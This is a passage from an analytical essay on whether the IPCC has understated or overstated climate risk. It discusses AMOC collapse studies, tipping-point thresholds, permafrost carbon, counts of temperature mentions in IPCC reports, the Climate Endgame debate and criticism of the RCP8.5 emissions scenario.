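Van Westen and colleagues proposed this transport of fresh water as a better warning signal. In their simulation, it reached a minimum about 25 years before the current tipped. They describe the AMOC as "on tipping course" because reconstructions of the past 40 years show the transport heading towards such a minimum, but the records are too short to show how far away that minimum is.

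They also tested the older statistics on their own simulation, where they knew when the collapse happened. Over the whole run, variance and autocorrelation fell as the collapse approached. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method estimated the date well for some of the 150-year periods but not most.

### The open letter of October 2024

Forty-four researchers, including Stefan Rahmstorf, warned Nordic governments in October 2024 that science had "greatly underestimated" the risk of a major change in the AMOC. The *Open Letter by Climate Scientists to the Nordic Council of Ministers* (Rahmstorf and Uotila, 2024) specifically criticizes the IPCC and cites four studies in support. All four appeared after AR6's cut-off date, so they can show that AR6 is out of date but not that the IPCC ignored evidence. Three rely on early-warning statistics, and the fourth is by van Westen and colleagues, who found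 those statistics unreliable.

The signatories were right that having only medium confidence in no collapse "is not reassuring", and that a collapse could begin this century and play out in the next. But they also asked ministers to act "even with a medium likelihood of occurrence", and AR6 never gave a medium likelihood of collapse. Perhaps this was just loose wording, but if specialists can confuse medium confidence in no collapse with a medium likelihood of one, ministers surely can too.

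According to the Icelandic Meteorological Office's *Nordic report on the impacts of a AMOC tipping urges stronger mitigation*, the letter helped prompt a workshop in Finland in October 2025, where researchers began a report on the consequences for the Nordic region.

### What counts as a collapse

In February 2025 several newspapers reported that the AMOC would probably survive the century. They were describing *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025), which examined 34 climate models after an instant quadrupling of carbon dioxide. After 90 years the current had weakened by 20 to 81%, with an average of 54%, but it had not stopped in any model. The current also continued in seven of the models when they were run with 0.3 Sv of extra fresh water.

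The AMOC did not stop completely in the models because strong winds over the Southern Ocean pull deep water to the surface, and an equal amount of water has to sink somewhere else. For the AMOC to stop, a similar circulation would have to develop in the Pacific and take over all the sinking. A Pacific circulation appeared in 91% of the models, but it averaged only 4.9 Sv, which was too weak to do this.

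In a RealClimate reply, *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* (2025), Rahmstorf called the disagreement a matter of "semantics, not physics", because Baker and colleagues count a collapse only when the flow reaches zero or reverses. Other researchers use the word when the deep circulation has stopped and only a weak, shallow, wind-driven flow remains. A current of 20 Sv that weakened by 81% would still carry 3.8 Sv, but Europe would lose most of the heat it brings. Baker and colleagues would say that the current had survived, while Drijfhout and colleagues, whose limit is 6 Sv, would probably call it a shutdown.

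Rahmstorf was right about the headlines, but the disagreement is not only about wording. On average across the 34 models, the current lost about half its strength and then levelled off, which is a serious change but not a shutdown by most definitions. Baker told Scientific American that "unlikely isn't impossible," which is a modest claim.

### Runs beyond 2100

Most climate simulations end in 2100. Drijfhout and colleagues collected 20 scenario runs from ten models that extended to 2300 or 2500. Under the highest emissions, the deep circulation shut down in all nine models that had such a run. The flow fell from 14–26 Sv in the late 20th century to 1–6 Sv. In each shutdown, deep winter mixing in the northern seas failed around the middle of this century, and the AMOC weakened over the following decades.

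Every extended run in which the current was below about 10 Sv in 2100 ended in a shutdown. Drijfhout and colleagues used this rule to classify the many runs that stop in 2100. A *Corrigendum* (Drijfhout, 2025) to the paper's closing paragraph confirmed the resulting shares:

| Emissions | Shutdown in the extended runs | Estimated share of models that shut down by 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 9 of 9 models | 70% |
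| Intermediate | 2 of 14 runs of one model, none of 5 of another | 37% |
| Low | 2 of 9 models | 25% |

These percentages weight every model equally, although many models share code and errors, and they depend on a rule derived from a small number of runs, so they are not probabilities. Still, the results come from the same generation of models that the IPCC used in AR6, and the main difference is that Drijfhout and colleagues looked past 2100.

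Fourteen runs of one model under intermediate emissions differed only in their starting conditions. The current shut down in two runs and recovered in the other 12. Near a threshold, then, whether the current collapses can depend on chance, so even a perfect model could give only a probability of collapse, not a date.

### Too stable or too unstable

Drijfhout signed the open letter and led the study of the extended runs. In a November 2026 paper, *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, he and Sanchez-Franks looked for reasons to doubt those runs. They point out that some recent models warm too much in response to carbon dioxide and react too strongly to cleaner air. The models' grids are also too coarse to show ocean eddies, which might help keep deep mixing going. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks say nobody has properly checked whether the models are too unstable, and they don't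 claim that the models probably are.

They also question how much fresh water matters as a trigger. In the projections, warming of the air starts the process and the salt feedback then takes over. Over the seas where deep mixing takes place, changes in heat matter at least ten times as much as changes in fresh water, even with Greenland's meltwater included. This complicates Rahmstorf's warning, in a statement from PIK, his research institute in Potsdam, that the models may well underestimate the risk because they leave out Greenland's meltwater. The omission does bias the models towards stability, but perhaps not by much.

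Measurements can't yet establish whether the AMOC is weakening. The Florida Current, which feeds it, has been broadly steady for four decades. The full AMOC record since 2004 shows a slight decline that is barely statistically significant, and researchers probably need 30 to 70 years of data to detect a trend. More worryingly, deep mixing in the Labrador Sea stopped at times between 2021 and 2023, and the deep southward flow has declined over the past two decades.

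*Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (Van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes another possible sign of an approaching AMOC collapse. In its detailed ocean model, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a northward drift in the same place since 1993, but no jump.

In 2007 and 2013, the IPCC put the chance of a collapse this century at no more than 10%. This was overconfident because the models it relied on might share a bias towards stability, though the true chance was not necessarily higher. The IPCC corrected the overconfidence in AR6 in 2021, and research since then gives much stronger reasons to worry about the centuries after 2100 than about any particular decade before it. The more lasting fault is that the IPCC's headline judgement concerns an abrupt collapse before 2100, while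 the greater danger seems to be a slow collapse that begins by then.

### Thresholds for other tipping elements

In 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues published the first widely used list of tipping points, *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues revised it in 2022, in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. The 2008 figures measure warming from 1980–1999, so the table adds 0.5°C to make them roughly comparable with the 2022 figures, which measure it from pre-industrial times.

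| Tipping element | Threshold in 2008 (°C) | Threshold in 2022 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 (0.8 to 3.0) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 3.5 to 5.5 | 1.5 (1.0 to 3.0) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.5 (2.0 to 6.0) |
| AMOC | 3.5 to 5.5 | 4.0 (1.4 to 8.0) |

Only the threshold for West Antarctica fell sharply, after the discoveries about its glaciers. The central estimates for the other three fell by about half a degree, and their ranges widened at both ends. The AMOC's range now runs from about today's level of warming to a level that hardly anyone expects this century, so its threshold is almost unknown.

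The lists also include different elements. The 2022 study dropped Arctic summer sea ice, which seems to shrink steadily with warming and has no clear threshold. It added the failure of deep mixing south of Greenland as a separate element, with a threshold of 1.8°C. Comparing how many tipping points each list places below 2°C would therefore be misleading.

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* lowered some estimates again. It put the threshold for warm-water coral reefs at 1.2°C of warming, down from 1.5°C in 2022, so the world has already passed it. It also found that the Amazon could be at risk from as little as 1.5°C once deforestation is included.

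The IPCC's view has moved in the same direction. Lenton and colleagues noted in 2019 that the panel once considered such large-scale shifts likely only above 5°C of warming, whereas its recent special reports suggested that some could happen between 1 and 2°C. AR6 placed the transition to high risk between 1.5 and 2.5°C, and AR7 is to have a chapter on abrupt change. The drop from 5°C exaggerates the change, because it takes more warming to make a shift likely than to make it possible. Even so, the IPCC has grown more concerned each time, which fits the charge of understatement better than the record on climate sensitivity does.

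### Carbon from thawing ground

Permafrost is ground that stays frozen all year. When it thaws, microbes break down the plant remains in it and release carbon dioxide and methane, which cause more warming. This feedback is mostly gradual and not a tipping point, although the ground can collapse suddenly in places.

Brysse and colleagues were right that the IPCC's projections had left out carbon from thawing permafrost. AR5 estimated, with low confidence, that the thaw could release 50 to 250 billion tonnes of carbon this century under the highest emissions scenario, but its main temperature projections did not include this carbon. AR4 had similarly warned about faster ice flow in the text but left it out of the headline numbers.

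The gap had only partly closed by AR6. In the Summary for Policymakers, the IPCC acknowledged that models did not fully include permafrost thaw, wetlands and wildfires, and it had high confidence that these would add to greenhouse gas concentrations. Most projections also fixed carbon dioxide concentrations in advance, so extra carbon from the ground could not have warmed the simulated climate. The IPCC did allow for thaw when it calculated how much carbon dioxide people could still emit.

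The error is probably modest for this century. AR6's chapter on the carbon cycle estimated that permafrost would release 3 to 41 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide by 2100 for each degree of global warming. With 3°C of warming, that is 9 to 123 billion tonnes. Since 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon warm the world by about 1.65°C, the thaw would add between 0.02 and 0.2°C, and methane would add some more. The carbon would keep escaping after 2100, and the IPCC has high confidence that the loss is irreversible for centuries.

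## Warming above 3 °C and societal collapse

Permafrost should add little warming this century, but human emissions could take the world past 3°C. In AR5, Working Group II acknowledged that few studies had tried to estimate the total global impact of that much warming. Even if every published figure is right, readers who get a detailed account of a 2°C world and a vague account of a 4°C world may conclude that 4°C is not much worse.

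### Counting temperatures

*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) tried to measure the gap by counting how often each temperature written in degrees Celsius appeared in AR5's three main reports and the special reports of 2018 and 2019. The researchers compared these counts with the probability of each level of eventual warming at a given concentration of carbon dioxide, using estimates from *Climate Shock*, a 2015 book by Weitzman and another economist, Gernot Wagner. The main comparison used 700 parts per million (ppm), a level that six of the nine higher-emissions scenarios they looked at pass by 2100.

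| Warming | Probability at 700 ppm | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | about two-thirds | just over 10% |
| 6°C or more | 10% | less than 1% |

More than half of all the mentions were of 1.5°C.

A sequel by Jehn, Luke Kemp and four colleagues, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), extended the count to IPCC reports published up to April 2022. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2°C about equally often. AR5 focused on 2°C, and AR6 focused on lower temperatures. In AR6, 49% of temperature mentions were of 1.5°C, and only 14% were of temperatures above 2°C.

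If anything, the counts overstate the attention given to the highest temperatures. The researchers checked 60 mentions of each temperature. Up to 4°C, 70 to 90% of the mentions referred to a change in the global average, but above 4°C only 10 to 40% did. AR5's Working Group II report mentioned 8°C three times. One mention was about local warming in the Arctic, and another was about the temperature that suits salmon best.

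### What a count of mentions misses

One sentence in AR6 gives the share of species at risk of extinction at 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5°C, which adds five mentions to the count, three of them at 3°C or above. A chart comparing crop yields under the lowest and highest emissions scenarios adds none if the scenarios are labeled only RCP2.6 and RCP8.5, even though RCP8.5 implies 4 to 5°C of warming by 2100. A sentence about how to keep warming to 1.5°C adds a mention of 1.5°C without describing the effects of that much warming.

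An anonymous critic raised the problem of scenario names when the 2021 paper appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The critic argued that almost all research on impacts compares RCP8.5 with a low scenario, and posted charts from the IPCC's impacts report on food, floods, fire and ocean life as evidence. The critic agreed that research neglects warming above 5°C, but the paper had made that claim about 3°C. Jehn and colleagues admitted that they had not known how much impact studies relied on those two scenarios. They added that each scenario covers a wide range of temperatures, so researchers should study specific temperatures too.

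The critic was largely right. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, counted scenario names in the Working Group II reports for AR5 and AR6 and found that RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5 made up about half of the mentions. Jehn also counted scenarios and found that mentions of RCP8.5 rose by about 10% between AR5 and AR6, so that count does not show a retreat from hot futures. Jehn and colleagues had reported the widest gap in the reports on impacts, but those reports often identify a hot future by its scenario rather than by its temperature, so a count of temperatures is least reliable there.

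Critics on the forum also objected to the probabilities because *Climate Shock* predates the Paris Agreement, emissions now look likely to be lower, and newer research has made very high climate sensitivity less likely. The objection about sensitivity is weak. A concentration of 700 ppm is 1.32 doublings of the pre-industrial 280 ppm, so the world would eventually warm by more than 3°C if sensitivity were above about 2.3°C. Under AR6's ranges, that is about 90% likely, and the chance of warming by more than 6°C is still roughly 10%.

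The objection about emissions is stronger. One critic quoted Liu and Raftery's 2021 forecast of 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.9°C.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of 3°C or more |
|---|---|
| *Climate Shock*, eventual warming at 700 ppm | about two-thirds |
| AR6's sensitivity ranges, eventual warming at 700 ppm | about 90% |
| AR6's sensitivity ranges, eventual warming at 550 ppm | just under half |
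| Liu and Raftery, warming by 2100 | about 40% |

All four figures are well above the 10% or so of mentions. But Jehn and colleagues found that, with the special report on 1.5°C excluded, the temperatures the reports focus on overlap with the probable warming at 550 ppm, which is about where they note governments' stated policies would lead. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from assuming high emissions and from including a report that governments requested specifically on 1.5°C.

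Governments' requests probably also explain the shift toward lower temperatures over time. Governments adopted a 2°C goal in 2010 and added a 1.5°C aspiration in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Jehn and colleagues suggest that the IPCC's consensus procedure and scientists' dislike of drama may have contributed. But both existed long before 2010, and the first four assessments covered high and low temperatures about equally. Authors can leave a gap in an assessment by answering the questions governments ask, even if they are not timid.

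### What Working Group II found at 3°C and above

AR6 did assess high warming. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions* (O’Neill, van Aalst and colleagues), the Working Group II chapter that draws the others together, says that assessing high warming "remains a high priority" after the Paris Agreement, partly because efforts to limit warming might fail. Michael Oppenheimer, who had criticised AR4 for neglecting extremes, was one of the chapter's two Review Editors.

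The IPCC gives some of its findings by level of warming in the Working Group II summary:

| Effect | 1.5°C | 2°C | 3°C | 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land species assessed as likely to face a very high risk of extinction | 3–14% | 3–18% | 3–29% | 3–39% |
| Direct flood damage compared with 1.5°C, without adaptation | 1 | 1.4–2 times | 2.5–3.9 times | – |

The lower, best-case figure for species is 3% at every level of warming from 1.5 to 4°C, and only the upper figure rises.

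O'Neill and colleagues have medium confidence that, from 3°C of warming, water managers start to reach hard limits, where no further measure can prevent the harm. They expect severe and widespread risks to infrastructure, health, coasts and livelihoods if warming is high and societies are also vulnerable or slow to adapt. They say these risks could amplify each other this century, and rate the evidence for this as limited but the agreement as high.

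The chapter offers little on global economic damage or war, both of which matter a great deal for catastrophic risk. It gives no robust range for economic damage because published estimates differ too much in method, although every method gives a wider spread at higher temperatures. It reports insufficient evidence to attribute any armed conflict to climate change so far. The IPCC has high confidence that climate influences conflict only weakly compared with social and economic factors, and medium confidence that weather extremes will increasingly affect violence within countries as warming rises. None of its headline findings gives a probability that climate change will kill a large share of humanity or cause societies to collapse.

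Since 2001 the IPCC has rated five "reasons for concern", broad categories such as extreme weather and large abrupt changes. O'Neill and colleagues note that the risk assigned to a given temperature has generally gone up from one assessment to the next. In AR5 only two of the five reached the highest level of risk within the range of warming considered, while in AR6 all five did, at temperatures between 1.2 and 4.5°C. As with tipping points, this rise fits the charge of understatement, but these are experts' ratings of how bad things would be, and no measurement can show which rating was correct.

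### The case for studying catastrophe

Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers should study the worst outcomes directly. They asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and called this "a dangerously underexplored topic". Kemp, who worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had also co-written both text-mining studies, which the article cites as evidence of neglect.

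The article gives three reasons for the neglect. International targets have drawn research towards 1.5 and 2°C. Climate scientists prefer to avoid drama, and the IPCC's consensus procedure may reinforce this. Studying how one disaster leads to another is harder than studying one hazard at a time. Kemp and colleagues cite Brysse, Oppenheimer and their co-authors for the second reason and add no new evidence.

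They also tried to define terms that people use loosely:

| Term | Definition in *Climate Endgame* |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | warming of 3°C or more by 2100 |
| Global decimation risk | the chance of losing at least 10% of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades |
| Global catastrophic risk | the same, but with a loss of 25% |
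| Societal collapse | political fragmentation or state failure, with a fast, lasting and large loss of capital and of the society's identity |
| Latent risk | a risk that lies dormant until conditions change |

In a world of 8 billion people, the 10% and 25% thresholds correspond to 800 million and 2 billion deaths. Kemp and colleagues call them "partly arbitrary". They chose 10% to represent a loss with historical precedent and 25% to represent one without. The definitions are still useful because researchers can try to estimate the probability of losing 10% of the population, which they can't do for an "existential" outcome until that term is defined.

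In the proposed research, researchers would study whether warming could cause mass extinctions and how it could kill or sicken people on a huge scale. They would also examine how far conflict, political instability and financial crises could spread the damage, then combine the results with other global dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". The article suggests tools such as expert elicitation and stress tests, in which researchers subject a model of, say, the world food trade to a standard set of disasters.

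Kemp and colleagues wanted the IPCC to produce a special report on catastrophic climate change, a subject none of its 14 special reports had covered. They pointed out that the 2018 report on 1.5°C had prompted a great deal of new research. The text-mining studies give their argument some support, because they show how strongly a government request can change what the IPCC writes about.

The article's best evidence of neglect is a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health. Only 189, or 9%, had a section on more extreme effects or on wider crises such as famine, migration and conflict. The review is more informative than a count of the temperatures mentioned in papers because the reviewers checked what the papers discussed. It also suggests how both sides of the dispute could be right. Many researchers have studied what 4°C would do to one crop or one river, but few have studied what happens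 when several harvests fail in the same year and governments ban food exports.

### The evidence for mass death

*Climate Endgame* is less convincing about how likely catastrophe is. Its most striking figure is that by about 2070 some 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. About 30 million people live in such places today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. The projection assumes fairly high emissions and rapid population growth, so part of the increase comes from births in countries that are already hot. Those 30 million people show that living at 29°C is survivable, though many of the 2 billion would have less money for cooling than people on the Gulf coast do.

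The article also cites AR6 for an estimate that half to three-quarters of humanity could face life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century. The number who would die depends heavily on their circumstances. According to the IPCC, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms between 2010 and 2020 was 15 times as high in highly vulnerable regions as in the least vulnerable ones. Fewer people could therefore die if poor countries grow richer, and more if some of those countries collapse.

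According to a study cited by Kemp and colleagues, the yearly chance of maize production losses above 10% in the top four producing regions is 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. Losses on that scale in most years would raise prices and cause hunger, especially if wheat or rice failed too. But much of the world's maize goes to animal feed and fuel, and farmers who lost a tenth of their crop almost every year would change what they plant. The losses would lead to 800 million deaths only if trade and aid also broke down.

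Kemp and colleagues think such breakdowns are plausible. They map where extreme heat would overlap with today's fragile states, and mark the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The map shows where these dangers might coincide, but not how often heat would cause a state to fail or start a nuclear war. AR6 also found the link to climate relatively weak at this step. In the article's historical examples, small regional changes in climate contributed to the collapse or transformation of several societies, but those societies had no global food trade to fall back on. Kemp and colleagues urge care in applying such cases to the modern world, whose connections can cushion a shock or spread it.

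*Climate Endgame* acknowledges that the closest attempts to work out how climate change could cause human extinction or global catastrophe are popular science books. *Reply to Kelman* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a response to a disaster researcher who wanted more use of older work, describes *Climate Endgame* as a perspectives piece that did not attempt a complete survey of the literature. *Climate Endgame* shows that billions of people could suffer serious harm, but it does not trace a path to 800 million deaths or show that one is likely.

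The case for research doesn't depend on such proof. If there were a 1% chance of losing 10% of humanity, the expected loss would be 8 million lives, and it would be valuable to find out whether the true chance was 0.01%, 1% or 5%. The answer would also help governments decide on emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight with particles in the stratosphere, which could itself cause a catastrophe if it stopped suddenly. But a lack of research is not evidence that the probability is high. *Climate Endgame* does not claim that civilisation will probably collapse, though some people cite it as proof that it will.

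### Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie's objections

Burgess and colleagues agreed that scientists should study catastrophes, but thought Kemp and colleagues had understated how much attention hot scenarios already receive. They also criticised SSP3-7.0, the emissions scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people, because it assumes no climate policy and heavy reliance on coal in 2100. They preferred SSP2-4.5 as a high-end case, for which AR6 gives a very likely warming range of 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100. They cited economic losses of about 2 to 15% of world output for warming in that range. Even in the most pessimistic of the standard economic futures, income per person more than doubles in most countries by 2100. If income doubled and climate change then reduced it by 15%, it would still be 70% higher than today.

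That calculation is a useful correction to the idea that 3°C means general ruin. But it is weak evidence about collapse, because it assumes that economies keep growing and then subtracts a percentage, so it cannot show whether growth would stop. AR6 also could not identify a robust range of damage estimates, so 15% is not an upper limit.

Burgess and colleagues also warned that talk of catastrophe can do harm. Forecasts of disastrous overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. In a recent international survey, 45% of young people said that thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives. In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered that research on nuclear winter had helped the movement for disarmament, and that false reassurance is dangerous too. The overpopulation forecasts were confident and wrong,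 which seems a better reason to estimate extreme risks carefully than to leave the subject to less careful people.

Their main answer was that counting emissions scenarios is a poor measure of how much research there is on catastrophe, because the same emissions can lead to very different temperatures and a fragile society could collapse at a lower level of warming. This is a good point, but it applies equally to the text-mining studies they cite a few lines later. If catastrophe can happen at 2°C, the share of mentions of warming above 3°C does not measure attention to catastrophe either.

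The reply also contains a calculation that readers could easily mistake for an estimate. Kemp and colleagues list five layers of risk: emissions, the response of the climate, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, they write, there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe across the whole chain. The arithmetic is right, since 1 − 0.99⁵ is 4.9%, but the 1% for each layer is an assumption, and the result also depends on how the layers combine:

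| Catastrophe happens if | Layers independent | Layers always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| any one layer fails | 4.9% | 1% |
| at least two layers fail | 0.1% | 1% |
| all five layers fail | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

Kemp and colleagues used the first rule, which is hard to defend for a chain because high emissions cause deaths only if the climate responds and people are vulnerable to the result. Under that rule, if failures tend to come together, the chance that at least one occurs falls from 4.9% towards 1%. Assuming independence is therefore not cautious, although Kemp and colleagues imply that it is because the layers affect one another. Connections between the layers raise the risk only if catastrophe requires several failures at once, and in that case the estimate under independence is far below 5%.

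### After 2022

Governments did not take up the proposal for a special report on catastrophe. In January 2024 they decided that the only special report in the AR7 cycle would be about cities. AR7's planned chapter on abrupt change will cover some of the physical science that Kemp and colleagues wanted assessed.

Much of the later work on extremes has also been about physical triggers. The simulations of the Atlantic circulation beyond 2100 and the revised thresholds in the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* help answer the first part of the *Climate Endgame* agenda. They make some large changes look more plausible but do not estimate how many people would die or which governments would fall. Jehn has since agreed that extreme warming is unlikely, and places the research gap mainly between 2 and 3.5 °C.

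Researchers also disagree about whose survival should count. In *The existential risk space of climate change*, Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) treat existential risk in terms of physical survival, basic human needs and whether places remain habitable, none of which has to involve the whole of humanity. The IPCC similarly wrote, with medium confidence, that rising seas pose "an existential threat" to some small islands and low-lying coasts. Small island developing states have about 65 million people in total, less than 1% of humanity, so even the loss of every one of these states would fall far short of both thresholds in *Climate Endgame*.

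## The highest emissions scenario and the charge of overstatement

Much of the research on the effects of 4°C of warming relies on RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, the highest emissions scenarios in AR5 and AR6. Critics say scientists' heavy use of these scenarios made the outlook seem too alarming, which is the opposite of what the least-drama hypothesis predicts.

### A century of coal

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and 8.5 is the forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world with 12 billion people by 2100, slow income growth, little trade in energy technology and no climate policy. Energy efficiency improves at half its historical rate. Cheap oil and gas run short and low-carbon technology makes little progress, so people burn coal and turn it into liquid fuel for vehicles.

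In RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold, according to *On the death of RCP8.5* by Hausfather, Peters and Forster. Riahi and colleagues put the rise in coal use at almost tenfold, probably because they counted from 2000, before China's coal boom. AR5's best estimate for this scenario was 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100.

In 2007, the IPCC asked for new scenarios but left researchers to develop them. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) explains that the researchers reviewed 324 published scenarios and chose four to span the range. They wanted an even number so that none would be the obvious middle one. RCP8.5, the highest of the four, was near the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy.

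That does not mean RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of happening, because modellers publish the scenarios that interest them, not a random sample of possible futures. Every scenario in this comparison also left out climate policy, so even if the percentile were a true probability, it would apply only to a world that did nothing about emissions for a century. If such a world had a 30% chance of occurring, the chance of emissions as high as RCP8.5's would be 10% of 30%, or 3%.

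### How it became "business as usual"

Riahi and colleagues themselves called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant high even among scenarios without climate policy, but other researchers often dropped "high-emission". The choice of the four scenarios encouraged this. The 2011 overview by van Vuuren and colleagues presents RCP8.5 as the only one without climate policy, although many published no-policy scenarios reached a forcing of only about 6 W/m². A biologist who wanted to compare a world with climate policy to one without it would naturally have picked RCP8.5.

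Hausfather and colleagues blame a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design both the RCPs and their latest replacements, says RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome" (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather 2026, in *Factcheck*).

The "business-as-usual" label for RCP8.5 spread widely. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, which is about coral reefs, uses it. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study of South Korea, describes RCP8.5 as what will happen if current emissions continue, although emissions triple in that scenario. The study then measures the effect of policy as the difference between RCP8.5, with 4.8°C of warming, and RCP4.5, with 2.8°C. If the world was heading for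 less than 4.8°C without such policy, this method overstates that effect.

According to a count quoted by The Blaze, a conservative US outlet, researchers were publishing about 20 studies a day using RCP8.5 in early 2020, and about 30 a day (roughly 11,000 a year) using RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 in 2026. The count does not separate studies that treated the scenario as a forecast from those that used it as a worst case, which is a legitimate use.

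### Is there enough coal?

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, made the most detailed case against RCP8.5. They pointed out that coal use per person had been roughly flat since the 1920s. It averaged 18 gigajoules a year after 1965, and China's boom raised it only to 21. Yet in 98% of the no-policy scenarios in AR5's database, coal use per person grew for a long period, by as much as 640%.

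Ritchie and Dowlatabadi traced this to a theory that the energy analyst Rogner published in 1997. It assumed that companies learn to extract fuel more cheaply, cutting the cost by 1% a year, so fuel that costs $40 a barrel to extract would cost $24 after 50 years. To estimate how much fuel the world could use, Rogner applied all the future savings at once to every known deposit. Coal that nobody could mine at a profit for decades therefore counted as cheap from the start. Some modellers applied the savings more gradually, but they still began with his enormous totals. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that the theory did not fit what had happened to coal.

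An earlier study had given RCP8.5 a 12% chance. It treated estimates of recoverable coal made between 1913 and 2008 as equally likely to be right, and more than 30% of them were above the highest modern figure. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that without the outdated estimates, the probability would be "virtually zero". They called the scenario "exceptionally unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale means a chance of at most 1%.

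Coal reserves can't settle the question alone, because they include only the coal that companies can extract profitably at today's prices with today's technology. But a different method gives a similar answer. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* used probabilistic projections of emissions and found a chance well below 1% that emissions in 2100 would exceed those in SSP5-8.5. The same projections leave a substantial chance that carbon dioxide emissions will continue in 2300, whereas all the standard scenarios reach zero by 2250. As a set, the standard scenarios may therefore overstate emissions this century and understate them in later ones.

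Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, objected mainly to how people used RCP8.5, and asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. On RealClimate, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt replied that dropping the phrase "business as usual" was fine with him, "but just not very substantive". The label matters more than that suggests, because it determines whether people read a simulation of a flooded city as a warning about an unlikely future or a forecast of the expected one, and a government should spend very different sums on the two.

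### The argument that emissions were on track

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy published the best-known defence of RCP8.5 the same year, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that RCP8.5 matched historical cumulative emissions to within 1%, and that it was also the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies. They considered its emissions in 2100 "highly plausible".

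Cumulative emissions are the right thing to measure if you care about warming, but they can stay close to a scenario for years after annual emissions have diverged from it. Suppose a scenario has emissions growing by 2% a year for 20 years, while real emissions grow at that rate for ten years and then stop growing. By the last year, real annual emissions are 18% below the scenario, but the cumulative total is only 6% below it.

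McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have since been closer to RCP4.5. Most of RCP8.5's extra coal use comes late in the century, so comparing the scenario with past emissions could not have tested that assumption. Schwalm and colleagues had a stronger case for using RCP8.5 to plan for the next few decades, when the scenarios differ less and using a high one does little harm.

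Working Group I accepted part of the criticism in AR6, where a chapter noted that recent changes in the energy sector made emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 unlikely. But the Summary for Policymakers gave projections for SSP5-8.5 alongside those for the other scenarios, without assigning the scenarios probabilities. This made a danger look more likely, whereas AR4's similar treatment of ice flow had made one look smaller.

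### The new scenarios

Researchers design new scenarios for each round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026), Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues proposed seven scenarios for the seventh round, CMIP7, which will feed into AR7. They judged that emissions as high as SSP5-8.5's "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

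The scenario designers asked modellers to make the new High scenario "as high as plausible". They define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they admit that this is a subjective judgement. In the High scenario, governments abandon existing climate policies, nationalism revives and clean energy costs fall more slowly. People burn considerably more fossil fuel than today's reserves contain, because the designers did not treat those reserves as a hard limit. The Medium scenario keeps the policies of 2025 in place and adds none.

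The scenario designers were not simply correcting an alarmist bias. Van Vuuren told Harvey (2026), in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone*, that some of the scientists involved in choosing the ceiling had expected a more extreme High scenario. The designers also dropped the most optimistic pathways, because emissions had not fallen fast enough to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

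In May, Hausfather and colleagues published warming estimates based on the placeholder versions of the scenarios in the April paper. The final emissions data came out on 1 September, and *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather 2026) re-estimates the warming using those data. Both sets of estimates come from a simple climate model matched to AR6's range for climate sensitivity. The chances for SSP5-8.5 and High in the last column are rough estimates from a smooth curve through the published ranges.

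| Scenario | Warming by 2100, median and 5–95% range (°C) | Chance of 4°C or more by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.6 (3.5 to 6.2) | about 80% |
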